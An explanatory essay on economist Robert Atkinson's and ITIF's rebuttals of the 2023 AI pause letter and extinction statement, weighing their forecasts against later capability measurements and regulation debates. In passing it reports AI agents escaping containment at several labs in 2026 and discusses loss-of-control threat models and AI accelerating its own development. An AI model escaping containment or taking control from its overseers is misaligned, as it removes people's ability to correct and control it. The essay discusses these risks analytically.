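# Robert D. Atkinson's response to the AI extinction warnings of 2023

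## Atkinson, his think tank and the warnings he answered

Robert D. Atkinson is a Canadian-American economist who founded the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology-policy think tank in Washington. He holds that artificial intelligence is a tool like earlier tools, that no good evidence supports talk of it wiping out humanity, and that such talk does harm because it frightens legislators into writing bad laws. He had made most of this case by 2016 and made it again from 2023, when some of the best-known people in AI signed public warnings about where the technology was heading.

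### Career and politics

Atkinson took his doctorate at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, where his field was city and regional planning. In the 1990s he worked at the Office of Technology Assessment, which then advised Congress on technology, and later became vice president of the Progressive Policy Institute, a centrist Democratic think tank. He left to found ITIF in 2006 and ran it for twenty years. Daniel Castro took over as president on 4 May 2026 (ITIF 2026), and Atkinson stayed on as a senior fellow. ITIF's page about him, *Robert D. Atkinson*, lists appointments under every president from Clinton to Biden. The first Trump administration chose him for the G7's Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence.

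ITIF promotes policies meant to speed up innovation and raise productivity, and technology companies are among its donors. It includes the Center for Data Innovation, which Castro used to direct. Castro and two other colleagues of Atkinson's, David Moschella and Hodan Omaar, have written on AI risk in their own names. Moschella co-wrote the 2024 book *Technology Fears and Scapegoats* with Atkinson, and Omaar rejected the comparison between AI and the atomic bomb in July 2023. Their views are close to Atkinson's but not always the same.

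Atkinson's opposition to AI rules does not come from a general dislike of government. In ITIF's podcast *Remaining Realistic and Optimistic About the Promise of the Future*, recorded shortly before the 2024 book came out, he called himself "maybe a moderate, maybe slightly left of the center, Clintonite". He wants more industrial policy, meaning government support for chosen industries, and said this is where he disagrees with free-market friends who share his enthusiasm for technology. He has since gone further, arguing in November 2026 that the United States cannot rely on market capitalism to win its economic contest with China. On the podcast he also allowed that giving up some innovation for some safety through regulation can be a fair trade, though he mocked the idea that regulation itself produces innovation.

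### The pause letter and the extinction statement

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from new technology, responded with an open letter dated 22 March, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The pause letter, as it is usually known, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to cover every major developer. The letter asked governments to impose it if the companies could not arrange it quickly. Meanwhile, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, with outside auditors, to make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also asked for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm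 and public money for safety research.

The proposed pause concerned the few companies that could train a model beyond GPT-4, a narrower request than much of the later argument about it suggests. In the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the organisers said they did not want to stop AI research in general or withdraw products already on the market.

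The grounds, however, were broad enough that someone worried only about propaganda and automation could have signed in good conscience. The signatories described an "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could understand, predict or reliably control. They posed their worries as questions about propaganda flooding information channels, the automation of fulfilling jobs, nonhuman minds that might outnumber and replace people, and the loss of control of civilisation.

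The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award (computing's highest prize); Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI; the economist Daron Acemoglu; and the entrepreneurs Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak. Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 names on 29 March, and by 5 May there were 27,565. Institute staff had written the letter in consultation with Bengio, Russell and the heads of several AI nonprofits. Pranksters added some false names in the first days, after the letter leaked before its embargo ended.

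The signatories wrote that developers should build powerful systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and the risks manageable, and that this confidence must be better founded when the possible effects are bigger. This comes close to the precautionary principle, the rule that governments should restrict a technology until someone has shown it to be safe. The signatories applied it to one class of model, but Atkinson had been arguing against the principle itself for years.

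On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a much shorter text, the *Statement on AI Risk* (the extinction statement). Its single sentence says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a priority for the whole world, on a level with pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to entire societies. In a preamble, the organisers explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they wanted to make it common knowledge how many experts took those risks seriously. Bengio signed again, as did his fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton and the chief executives of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Nobody in Meta's leadership signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

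The pause letter requests a specific action, with a minimum length and a fallback if companies refuse. The extinction statement ranks the risk from AI with pandemics but proposes no action. That probably explains why Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed the statement but are not among the prominent signatories of the letter, which would have required their own companies to stop work. An argument that a six-month halt would be costly or useless therefore answers the letter but not the statement. To answer the statement, Atkinson has to show that the risk is negligible, or at least too small to rank with pandemics.

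An existential risk is a risk of permanently losing humanity's future prospects, with human extinction as the extreme case. The warnings mostly concern systems that did not exist in 2023. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. The Future of Life Institute used a higher standard, requiring machines to be "competitive with humanity's best at almost any task". Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every domain.

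Dafoe and Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that the danger lies in deploying an optimising system more intelligent than the people who specified its objectives. Its behaviour would be hard to predict, and the result might be impossible to undo. On this account, a highly capable system pursuing a badly chosen goal could be dangerous without becoming conscious or hating people.

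### The first round, 2014 to 2016

Little of this was new. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had published *Superintelligence* in 2014, and within a year famous people were repeating its theme. Fortune (2015) collected the best-known remarks. Stephen Hawking thought full AI "could spell the end of the human race", Bill Gates did not understand why some people were unconcerned, and Musk, who compared the research to "summoning the demon", gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million. By 2023 anyone could try the technology, and the people building it had joined those giving the warning, but many of the other names were the same. That May, an essay in Fortune (2023) recalled the earlier dispute and the prize that Atkinson's think tank had created for those it considered enemies of progress.

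Atkinson had developed his answer before he applied it to AI. Atkinson (2014), in *Tech Fear-Mongering Must Stop*, warned that an "increasingly vocal group of neo-Luddites" threatened the American economy and society. The original Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machinery in the early nineteenth century; ITIF uses the word for anyone who tries to hold back a new technology. In February 2015, ITIF (2015) announced that the first of its annual Luddite Awards, for 2014, had gone to four states that had stopped the carmaker Tesla from selling directly to customers. A year later, Tesla's chief executive, Musk, was himself among those ITIF accused of Luddism.

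In between, Atkinson debated the matter with Russell in public, on the ITIF panel *Are Super Intelligent Computers Really A Threat to Humanity?* (30 June 2015). The other panellists were the computer scientists Manuela Veloso and Ronald Arkin, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. The two sides were fairly close. According to McQuinn's *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?* (2015), Atkinson agreed that work on building in safety precautions should already be under way, but objected to dwelling on "doomsday scenarios", which might cut off research funding or set off a backlash. The panellists guessed that superhuman machines might arrive in anywhere from 5 to 150 years.

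The tone was harsher by December. On the 21st, ITIF published ten nominees for the 2015 award, including states that limited licence-plate readers and campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons. "Alarmists" touting an AI apocalypse were first on the list, and the announcement named Musk and Hawking (ITIF, 2015). According to the accompanying report, it was debatable whether machines would ever become fully autonomous, but the possibility was certainly "a long, long way off (more like a century than a decade)". *Tech think-tank calls Tesla's Elon Musk a 'luddite'* (Price, 2015) quoted the report at length. Gizmodo attributed the passage about autonomy to Atkinson himself, and also quoted his fear that the campaign would leave money for controlling AI but none for advancing it.

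Russell and Tegmark (2015) replied three days later in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*. (Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist, is president of the Future of Life Institute.) They wrote that thousands of AI researchers had endorsed the agenda ITIF was attacking, and that Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, two founders of the field, had voiced the same worry decades earlier. If such people were Luddites, "then the word has lost its meaning". On weapons, they pointed out that biologists and chemists had supported bans on biological and chemical arms without harming their sciences. On timing, they said it made sense to begin because researchers' estimates ranged from never to not very far off, and the hardest safety questions might take decades to answer. They added that funding was not shrinking, since investment in AI had reached a record and OpenAI had just started with a billion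 dollars, partly from Musk.

They ended by writing that ITIF, under Atkinson, had "a distinguished record of arguing against misguided policies arising from ignorance of technology" and that they hoped it would return to that tradition. They called managing the effects of a powerful technology "not Luddism, but common sense".

The best point in Russell and Tegmark's reply is about lead time. A problem a century away may still need decades of preparation, so the point holds even on Atkinson's own forecast. They also accused ITIF of calling safety research unnecessary, but that was not Atkinson's considered view; he had supported such work in June. They really disagreed about public alarm. Russell and Tegmark wrote that the aim of their movement was "not to slow down AI research", but in 2023 both signed the pause letter. They could fairly answer that it covered only the most advanced systems,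 but Atkinson correctly suspected that the warnings would turn into demands for delay. His worry about funding, though, was already at odds with the figures in 2015.

The public vote closed in January 2016, and on 19 January ITIF (2016) gave the award to "a loose coalition of scientists and luminaries" who had "stirred fear and hysteria". They received 27 percent of the vote in a field of ten. Press reports tended to describe the award as a prize for Musk and Hawking. Atkinson said in ITIF's release that neither man was personally a Luddite, but that they had "given aid and comfort" to a neo-Luddite mood. He told the news site CNET, in remarks that ITIF (2016) reposted, that raising the question of safe development was "not inappropriate" and that "the problem is their tone scares people". This is a much milder charge than the award's name implies. The writer Lewis Perelman objected to the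 name in ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those “Luddite” Awards*, arguing that an honest critic would point out the errors in a distorted worry without using a smear.

### The case before ChatGPT

In *“It’s Going to Kill Us!” and Other Myths About the Future*, published in June, Atkinson (2016) disputed five beliefs he saw as errors: that AI would destroy most jobs, make people stupid, end privacy, entrench bias and finally exterminate the human race. He replied to the last that we would be lucky to get machines "smart enough to make us a sandwich".

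Atkinson's joke reflected a forecast. He wrote that computer chips were improving more slowly and that progress in AI "outside of deep learning" was relatively modest. Deep learning trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. It is the method behind ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the area he excepted turned out to matter more than the rest of AI. He added that minds and machines are entirely different systems, and he quoted the roboticist Rodney Brooks on people's habit of seeing a machine do one thing well and assuming it is generally competent.

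Atkinson also made an argument that does not depend on any forecast. He wrote that even if people could build machines with human-level intelligence, the machines would remain under control because "we would never build them unless they are largely safe", as with any product on the market. This assumes that developers can tell beforehand whether such a system is safe, and that they will hold back when it is not. Dafoe and Russell doubted the first assumption, and the pause letter's signatories, who described a race, doubted the second. Most of the later dispute concerns these two assumptions.

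Atkinson proposed that policymakers follow an "innovation principle" instead of the precautionary principle. They would presume that AI will be good and deal with risks "if and when they arise". That is a sensible rule for harms a society can survive and learn from, but the dispute is over whether AI could cause a harm that society would not survive. He also argued that delay would slow income growth and medical progress. He asked governments to spend significantly more on AI research, including research to make the systems safer, more secure and more transparent.

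Much of this changed little after ChatGPT. The 2016 paper described AI systems as "no different than shovels or tractors", and Atkinson later described large language models as "just software" in a written statement to the Senate's AI forum. His explanation for the fear of AI did change. The 2016 paper attributed it to technophobia, opportunism, ignorance and a press seeking clicks. The later argument also concerns organised money, particularly from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar or hour. Part of the movement treats AI catastrophe as a top priority, and its main funder of AI safety work was Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. Critics in this later debate also began using "doomer" for people who think AI may well destroy humanity, though many of those people dislike the label.

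## His claim that the danger is not real

Since ChatGPT's release, Atkinson has argued against the danger mostly in short remarks while discussing something else. His think tank's fullest reply to the extinction statement is an essay by his colleague David Moschella. The two men reach much the same conclusion, but Moschella makes more claims, and some of the weaker steps in the argument are his alone.

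### Atkinson's own premises

In November 2023 Atkinson published a list of ten claims he had heard at a Senate forum on AI and work and thought wrong, ITIF's *Top 10 Things I Disagreed With*. Most of the list is about jobs, but two items bear on how powerful AI might become. With a podcast remark and the general thesis of his 2024 book, they give an argument with four premises:

1. AI has gone through growth and stagnation since the 1950s. It is growing now, but it is no "tsunami", and electricity, steel and the internal combustion engine set off faster change.
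2. To expect AGI within five years is a category error. Atkinson again quoted Rodney Brooks, who compared such mistakes to seeing more efficient car engines and concluding that warp drives are "just around the corner".
3. It is absurd to compare AI with the atomic bomb when voice assistants fail at simple questions.
4. Popular fears about technology have mostly been myths, so a new one deserves suspicion.

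If all four hold, machines that could threaten humanity are too remote to plan around.

Atkinson made the remark about spurts while arguing about employment, where the speed at which firms adopt a technology matters most. He added that ChatGPT had caught on because it was fascinating and easy to use, and in his written statement to the forum he denied that technical change was accelerating at all. He may well be right about adoption. But the extinction warnings concern what the best system in a laboratory can do, and such a system could be dangerous before hospitals and insurers installed it. The history of booms and stalls gives some reason to expect another stall, but we can't tell from it when that would happen or how capable AI systems would be by then.

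Brooks complained about "suitcase words" such as "learning", which hold several meanings and so make a narrow skill sound like a general one. The warning is useful, but the comparison with warp drives assumes the point in dispute. No improvement to a combustion engine will produce faster-than-light travel, because the physics is different. Whether more training of neural networks produces general competence is an empirical question, and in 2023 nobody knew the answer. Atkinson offered the quotation without further argument. The five-year forecast he objected to runs until late 2028, so nobody can judge it yet.

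The atomic bomb remark was a response to Margrethe Vestager, then the European Union's competition chief, who was speaking in Washington the day Atkinson recorded the ITIF podcast. By his account, she had compared the arrival of AI with the development of the bomb. "I can't even get Siri or Alexa or any of these things" to give the right answer, he said, and now people worried that AI would be an atomic bomb. The joke is fair as a criticism of the products, but neither assistant then ran on a model like GPT-4, so they were a poor sample even of the AI of the day. The people who signed the warnings were mostly worried about systems nobody had built. Weak products show that the field still has some distance to go, not that progress will stop before AI becomes dangerous. Anyone who uses them to reassure the public should also explain what to conclude when the products get better.

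The remaining argument is from technology's track record. In *Technology Fears and Scapegoats*, Atkinson and Moschella (2024) dispute forty common charges against technology and the companies that make it, covering AI as well as privacy, jobs and polarisation. The ITIF announcement describes the charges as "mostly myths, falsehoods, and exaggerations" and technology's effect on society as overwhelmingly positive. This is a reasonable general prior, since plenty of technology panics have come to nothing. However, the publisher's summary limits the verdict to the impact of technology "thus far", which matters for extinction because no society can have human extinction in its past, so the record would be clean whatever the danger. The record is much better evidence about job losses or privacy, where societies have lived through a countable number of both false alarms and real harms.

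### Moschella's reply to the extinction statement

ITIF published Moschella's essay *There's Little Evidence for Today's AI Alarmism* (2023) about two weeks after the extinction statement. He started with the word "mitigating", which he took to imply a danger that people can reduce but never remove. He wrote that the word suits viruses and atomic bombs, but that many AI risks were "still vague and speculative" and others looked manageable and much less deadly.

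He then rejected the statement's comparisons of AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The pandemic comparison fails, he argued, because a virus should be contained or eradicated, while AI is a valuable tool that people want to use. He added that the world had handled Covid-19 badly, and asked whether anyone wanted bodies as powerful as the World Health Organization overseeing AI. He said the nuclear comparison fails because AI is not mainly a military technology, and because governments should not try to stop its spread as they have with nuclear weapons. Mutually assured destruction has also long restrained the nuclear powers, and he expected AI-guided weapons to become part of that balance without upsetting it.

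Most of this is true, but little of it bears on the statement. The signatories ranked AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a priority. They did not claim that it spreads like a virus or that treaties could contain it like uranium. Moschella's differences would be good objections to copying the non-proliferation regime, which some people did propose, but the one-sentence statement does not propose it. His point about Covid-19 could also support the warning, since institutions that perform badly when a disaster arrives quickly have a reason to prepare earlier.

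Moschella preferred to compare AI with climate change. Fossil fuels, like AI, are widely used and bring great benefits along with real and potential downsides, and their harm builds up over time. Decades of warnings, scientific panels and summits have led to gradual change in business and society, and he thought the same gradual course "the best and most likely path forward" for AI. In making this comparison, he conceded that AI may pose a society-wide risk. The remaining disagreement is about how quickly the harm could come and whether it could be reversed. Gradual correction works if the early harms are visible, resemble the later ones and leave people able to act. Those who fear a loss of control think the worst outcome might come with little notice and allow no second attempt. Moschella assumed that the risks of AI "typically build up over time" and gave no argument for it. Climate policy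 is also an awkward model, since many people who work on it think that gradual change has been too slow.

### Splitting the fear into twelve

Moschella built his essay around a list of twelve fears and answered each one. He thought AI became less scary when people considered the threats one at a time. He has a point about several of them. Better data can reduce bias. Schools can deal with plagiarism by testing students offline, and viewers may learn to distrust faked video as they learned to distrust edited photographs. He also conceded that deepfakes were a serious problem and wanted legislation to protect privacy. Someone who read the extinction statement with a vague dread made up of these worries might reasonably feel better after reading his essay.

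But only two of the twelve fears have much to do with extinction, and his answers to them are brief. He answered the fear that machine intelligence will soon surpass people by saying that this "won't happen for a very long time, if ever", and that there would be "plenty of time to gauge the best path forward". He answered the fear that AI systems will go rogue and take control by saying that this "remains the stuff of science fiction" and that there was little evidence people would lose ultimate control. The first answer is a forecast, and the second is an observation that AI systems have not taken control, which everyone accepted.

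Dividing the problem also hides how the parts combine. Moschella allowed that an AI system's output may not be fully explainable, but said the organisations using it would still be accountable. He allowed that people will always disagree about whose values to build in. He thought no country could keep a decisive lead unless others stopped competing, and said China "surely won't". Each answer is tolerable by itself, but together they describe powerful systems that people cannot fully explain, with contested goals, built by rivals who will not slow down. That is close to the situation the pause letter described. Accountability after the fact is a good remedy for a biased loan decision, but not for a disaster that leaves nobody able to hold anyone accountable.

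Moschella's complaint about the signatories is harder to dismiss. He wrote that he first thought "they must be seeing something that I don't", so he listened to their interviews, but heard only familiar fears, with a surprising amount about student essays. Experts who warn of extinction and then talk about plagiarism have not made their case. But the written arguments were better than the interviews, and Moschella does not address Dafoe and Russell's point about badly chosen objectives in his essay.

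Critics at the Distributed AI Research Institute, which campaigns on the present harms of AI, said that talk of extinction distracted regulators from exploited labour, stolen data and biased algorithms. When the statement came out, Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, replied that societies can manage several risks at once. He said in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning* that it would be reckless to attend only to present harms and also reckless to ignore them. This also answers Moschella's advice to concentrate on "a small number of actual problems", since a government can police deepfakes and pay for research on control in the same year. But it shows only that attention to the larger risk need not crowd out the smaller ones. Moschella mainly doubted that the larger risk was real, and Hendrycks's reply gives no reason to think it is. Attention and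 money are also limited, so how much of either the risk should get still depends on how likely it is.

### The forecasts against the record

Atkinson's spurts and Moschella's "very long time" are claims about pace, which can now be checked against three years of evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a large set of mostly software tasks, then calculates each model's time horizon, the task length at which the model fails half the time. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated the measurements in November with much longer tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and the plot before the update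 had shown horizons doubling every four months. An earlier METR paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with signs of a faster trend from 2024.

The exact horizon estimates are uncertain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) put one leading model's horizon at about 12 hours in March 2026, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The leading model in January had a horizon of about five hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, but by March thought this much too conservative. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous reanalysis, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in the human timings could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either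 direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

Equal multiples may not mean equal progress, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes the early growth somewhat less impressive. It affects the growth since March 2025 less, because that growth began above half an hour, which is about where the easy stretch ends.

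A more serious doubt is whether such tasks resemble ordinary work, and Brooks's warning about narrow skills still partly applies here. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, Newsroom America reported. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

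Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons projected from benchmark scores with data from inside two AI companies. For the same models, at 80 percent reliability, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found on its own research work and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap should make people careful about reading a 12-hour horizon as a day and a half of an employee's work. OpenAI's internal horizon grew from June to October, but far more slowly than forecast. According to Newsroom America, the models' designs for evaluations had also improved, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer models.

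On METR's main measure, the models of 2026 are far ahead of those Atkinson was describing in 2023. Progress may still stall, but an argument that relied on slow progress has lost its main support. Moschella's forecast has a similar problem. It is not strictly wrong, because nobody has shown that machines now surpass people in general, but "plenty of time" looks like a poor basis for planning, and would look worse if AI were speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined that question with access to internal data, and press reports said it concluded that the pace of progress at the company may have doubled. Outsiders cannot check that figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

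Moschella's remark about "little evidence" of losing control is also less convincing now. LawAI (2026), a legal research institute, noted that during the summer of 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute all announced serious failures to contain AI agents. People did remain in ultimate control, as he had claimed, but he could not now dismiss the whole subject as science fiction.

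### The warning of September 2026

None of this shows that a highly capable system would kill people. That question came up again in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post passed 150 million views, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*, and several better-known people backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Geoffrey Hinton said 10 percent was not an unreasonable estimate. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's centre for AI standards,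 feared an irreversible loss of control in the very near term and said most people could die.

These statements are good evidence of what AI developers believe but weaker evidence about extinction, because nobody can derive such percentages from past cases. The Next Web observed that an old argument was getting a reaction on a new scale, so Moschella could fairly repeat his 2023 complaint. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026), published in *The Nation*, took the recent reports about AI's destructive power as grounds for fear and aggressive regulation. This argument works against someone who denies that AI is powerful, but it does not settle whether AI could kill everyone.

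The testimony weakens Atkinson's 2016 premise that people would never build human-level machines unless they were largely safe. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence (making such a system reliably pursue the goals its makers intend) and was "not clearly on track to". Anthropic, where he worked, was still developing more capable models. Either Hubinger is wrong about the danger, or at least some developers will go ahead without knowing that the result is safe.

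Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, called the alarm a "doom loop" and said that markets, cooperation within the industry and engagement with government could reduce the harms. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) distinguishes AI safety from AI doom. The most useful critic for Atkinson's purposes is the AI researcher Gary Marcus, because his argument does not depend on slow progress. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) accepts that machines will presumably become superintelligent one day and that AI is already doing harm, but he denies that anyone has shown how a hostile motive and superintelligence would lead to the death of every human. He thinks the best attempt is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (who sat on Atkinson's 2015 panel), but he finds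 its account of the actual extinction weak. He also writes that the "Doomers" seem to know nothing about how war works, although they are in effect predicting one.

Marcus's objection is better than anything in Atkinson's four premises, because another jump in the METR figures would not refute it. People are numerous, live almost everywhere and would fight back, so killing all of them is much harder than causing a catastrophe. Those who warn of extinction can reply that they need not name the method, because a system that outthinks people might find one that nobody has thought of. This reply has some force, but it makes the claim difficult to test, and the public would have to accept the conclusion largely on trust.

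His objection, however, addresses only part of existential risk. Existential risk also includes a permanent loss of control over the future, even if billions of people survive it, and Christiano warned of an irreversible loss of control in which most people could die. To answer that warning, a critic has to show that people could recover control from systems more capable than themselves. Atkinson's remarks about spurts and voice assistants do not address this question, and Moschella wrote two sentences about it.

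## His claim that fear of AI produces bad regulation

Atkinson argues that alarm about AI leads governments to adopt hurried or precautionary rules. These rules slow the development and use of AI, he says, and the country that adopts them loses productivity and loses ground to China. He could be right that fear produces bad laws even if he is wrong about the danger. He has mostly made the argument about regulation in relation to jobs, and his colleagues Daniel Castro and Hodan Omaar made the parts about extinction.

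### From alarm to rules

Castro, who then directed the Center for Data Innovation, answered the pause letter on 29 March 2023 in *The Sky Is Not Falling*. He wrote that the signatories had "no evidence" that large language models posed an unprecedented existential risk, and he called it outrageous to compare such models with human cloning and eugenics. The signatories had made a weaker comparison, mentioning these in a footnote as examples of things society had paused before. Castro thought the bigger risk was that lawmakers would not realise how much good AI could do. This was a prediction, and he gave no example of a lawmaker whom the fears had misled.

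Atkinson (2023) addressed this theme on 1 November in his written statement to the Senate's AI Insight Forum, a series of listening sessions led by Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader. He wrote that fearful speculation about jobs was untrue and would "fuel opposition to AI progress". As evidence he cited a Vox article in favour of slowing AI down and the pause letter. He described the letter as a call for a moratorium on "AI research", though it covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4. Tegmark (2023) had made this point at a forum session eight days earlier, complaining that many headlines had missed it.

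Atkinson's two examples show alarmed people asking for slower AI, but neither shows a legislature agreeing. He had better evidence on employment. In the *Top 10* list that ITIF published after the session, he wrote that Washington had apparently reached a consensus that AI should complement workers and not eliminate jobs. This consensus could well produce rules against automation, but it comes from fear of unemployment, and people can share it without believing that AI threatens anyone's life.

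Alarm about extinction had some effect on governments. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't*, published six months after the letter, credited it with making deep fears about AI respectable. Voters told pollsters they were worried, the White House got technology companies to make safety commitments, and regulators from Europe to China hurried to finish their rules. But the commitments were voluntary, and Anthony Aguirre, who had organised the letter, thought they were "not nearly up to the task".

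Atkinson's claim depends most on Europe, since his Senate statement named the European Union's rules as the restrictive kind to avoid. But the European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, well before ChatGPT, and fear of extinction was not the main motive. Michael Frank, then of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, noted in the center's *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation* that the Act's supporters considered discrimination a greater threat than extinction. The later alarm did not create the law, but it may have made it stricter, since negotiators added duties for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared.

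Omaar (2023) addressed extinction directly at the forum's session on "doomsday scenarios" on 6 December. She described three ways in which very advanced AI might cause an existential catastrophe: an accident with a system whose goals do not match human values, deliberate misuse (to design a pathogen, for example), and a disruption of the balance between nuclear powers. She dismissed none of them, but she objected to religious language such as the investor Ian Hogarth's phrase "God-like AI", which she argued polarises the subject and hinders good-faith work on the risks. She compared such talk with the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth.

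The collider is an awkward comparison because physicists could answer the black-hole worry with existing evidence. Cosmic rays had been hitting the Earth with more energy than the collider's beams for billions of years. Nobody has comparable evidence about superintelligence. Omaar relied little on the comparison, and her conclusion was milder than Castro's. She wrote that since experts disagree about AGI and policymakers cannot tell who is right, policymakers have to contend with the possibility.

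She proposed an institute modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, which would write tests for AGI, watch for its arrival and prepare a response. She preferred this to a scientific panel like the one on climate change, because there was still too little AI safety research to support a solid consensus. The institute would help little if a system became dangerous before it met the agreed definition of AGI, but it would be cheap and slow nobody down. Her proposal suggests that even one of Atkinson's own colleagues thought existential risk could be taken seriously without heavy regulation.

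### From rules to slower AI

Atkinson complains that regulators no longer admit their rules have downsides. On a 2024 ITIF podcast, he mocked the idea that regulation spurs innovation. He said that both sides of American politics used to accept a trade-off between them and argued about how to balance the two, whereas Europeans now say that regulating AI heavily will somehow make people adopt it. As a counterexample, he cited ChatGPT, which he described as unregulated and the fastest-deployed technology in history.

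ChatGPT's rapid adoption shows that people will take up a product without rules to reassure them, but not how much rules would have slowed it. Atkinson had earlier said that people accepted it quickly because it was fascinating and easy to use. His colleagues rely more on the example of Europe. On 2 December 2026 the Center for Data Innovation blamed the EU's habit of regulating AI before it reaches the market for discouraging investment and leaving Europe behind. Some of that is probably true, but Europe was behind in software before it had an AI law. Atkinson's podcast guest, James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, warned against blaming any one policy for the slow growth that rich countries share, and the same caution applies here.

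Tegmark holds more or less the view that Atkinson was mocking. He told the Senate that AI innovation depends on regulation, and pointed to the Federal Aviation Administration and the Food and Drug Administration, under which air travel and the drug industry have flourished. These examples show that an industry can do well under strict rules, though it might have done better under lighter ones. He also argued that better oversight could probably have prevented the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, after which the United States authorised no new nuclear plants for more than thirty years.

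Pethokoukis had also used nuclear power as an example of a technology that Americans gave up and now miss. He and Tegmark agree that the backlash did harm, but Pethokoukis blames the backlash itself, while Tegmark blames the lax oversight that allowed the accident. Tegmark's explanation is a problem for Atkinson, because an AI disaster would probably lead to harsher laws than any open letter could. Someone who mainly wants to avoid bad regulation therefore has a reason to support effective rules to prevent one.

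Tegmark's own proposals, however, include the kind of rule Atkinson warns about. He wanted developers to prove that a highly capable system was suitable before deploying it. For systems far beyond human ability, he wanted no licences at all until "we can be absolutely certain" that sufficient protocols exist. Nobody is likely to reach absolute certainty, so this amounts to a ban. Tegmark thought a ban would sacrifice few benefits, because improved versions of existing systems could deliver nearly all those anyone had yet conceived. He attributed this large claim to "experts" without naming any. He also asked for registration of large purchases of computing power, liability for developers, and more federal money for safety research, which Atkinson himself had asked for in 2016.

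Frank's argument at CSIS is harder for ITIF to reject because he shares its dislike of the EU's approach. He thought the AI Act would do little about catastrophes while limiting the benefits of AI. He wanted Congress to begin with existential risk instead, because the subject had bipartisan support, even a small risk of extinction deserves attention, and starting with the worst harms would help prevent over-regulation elsewhere. A law aimed at a few very powerful systems could exempt a hospital's scheduling software, which a law covering every "high-risk" use might regulate.

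He had little to put in such a law, which weakened his case. He admitted to "a dearth of mature ideas for limiting extinction risk" and suggested measures such as requiring large AI companies to appoint a chief safety officer. He also did not speak for his institution. In CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis called the existential threat "nonsense with no basis in fact".

### What slower AI would cost

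In his Senate statement, Atkinson measured the cost of slower AI mainly in wages. If an insurance company automates its claims processing and cuts its staff by 10 percent, those workers may suffer, but millions of customers pay slightly lower premiums and spend the savings on other things, which creates jobs elsewhere. People who expect mass unemployment overlook these new jobs. Economists call this mistake the lump of labour fallacy, the belief that there is a fixed amount of work to do. He noted that American productivity had risen about sevenfold since 1900 with no lasting rise in unemployment.

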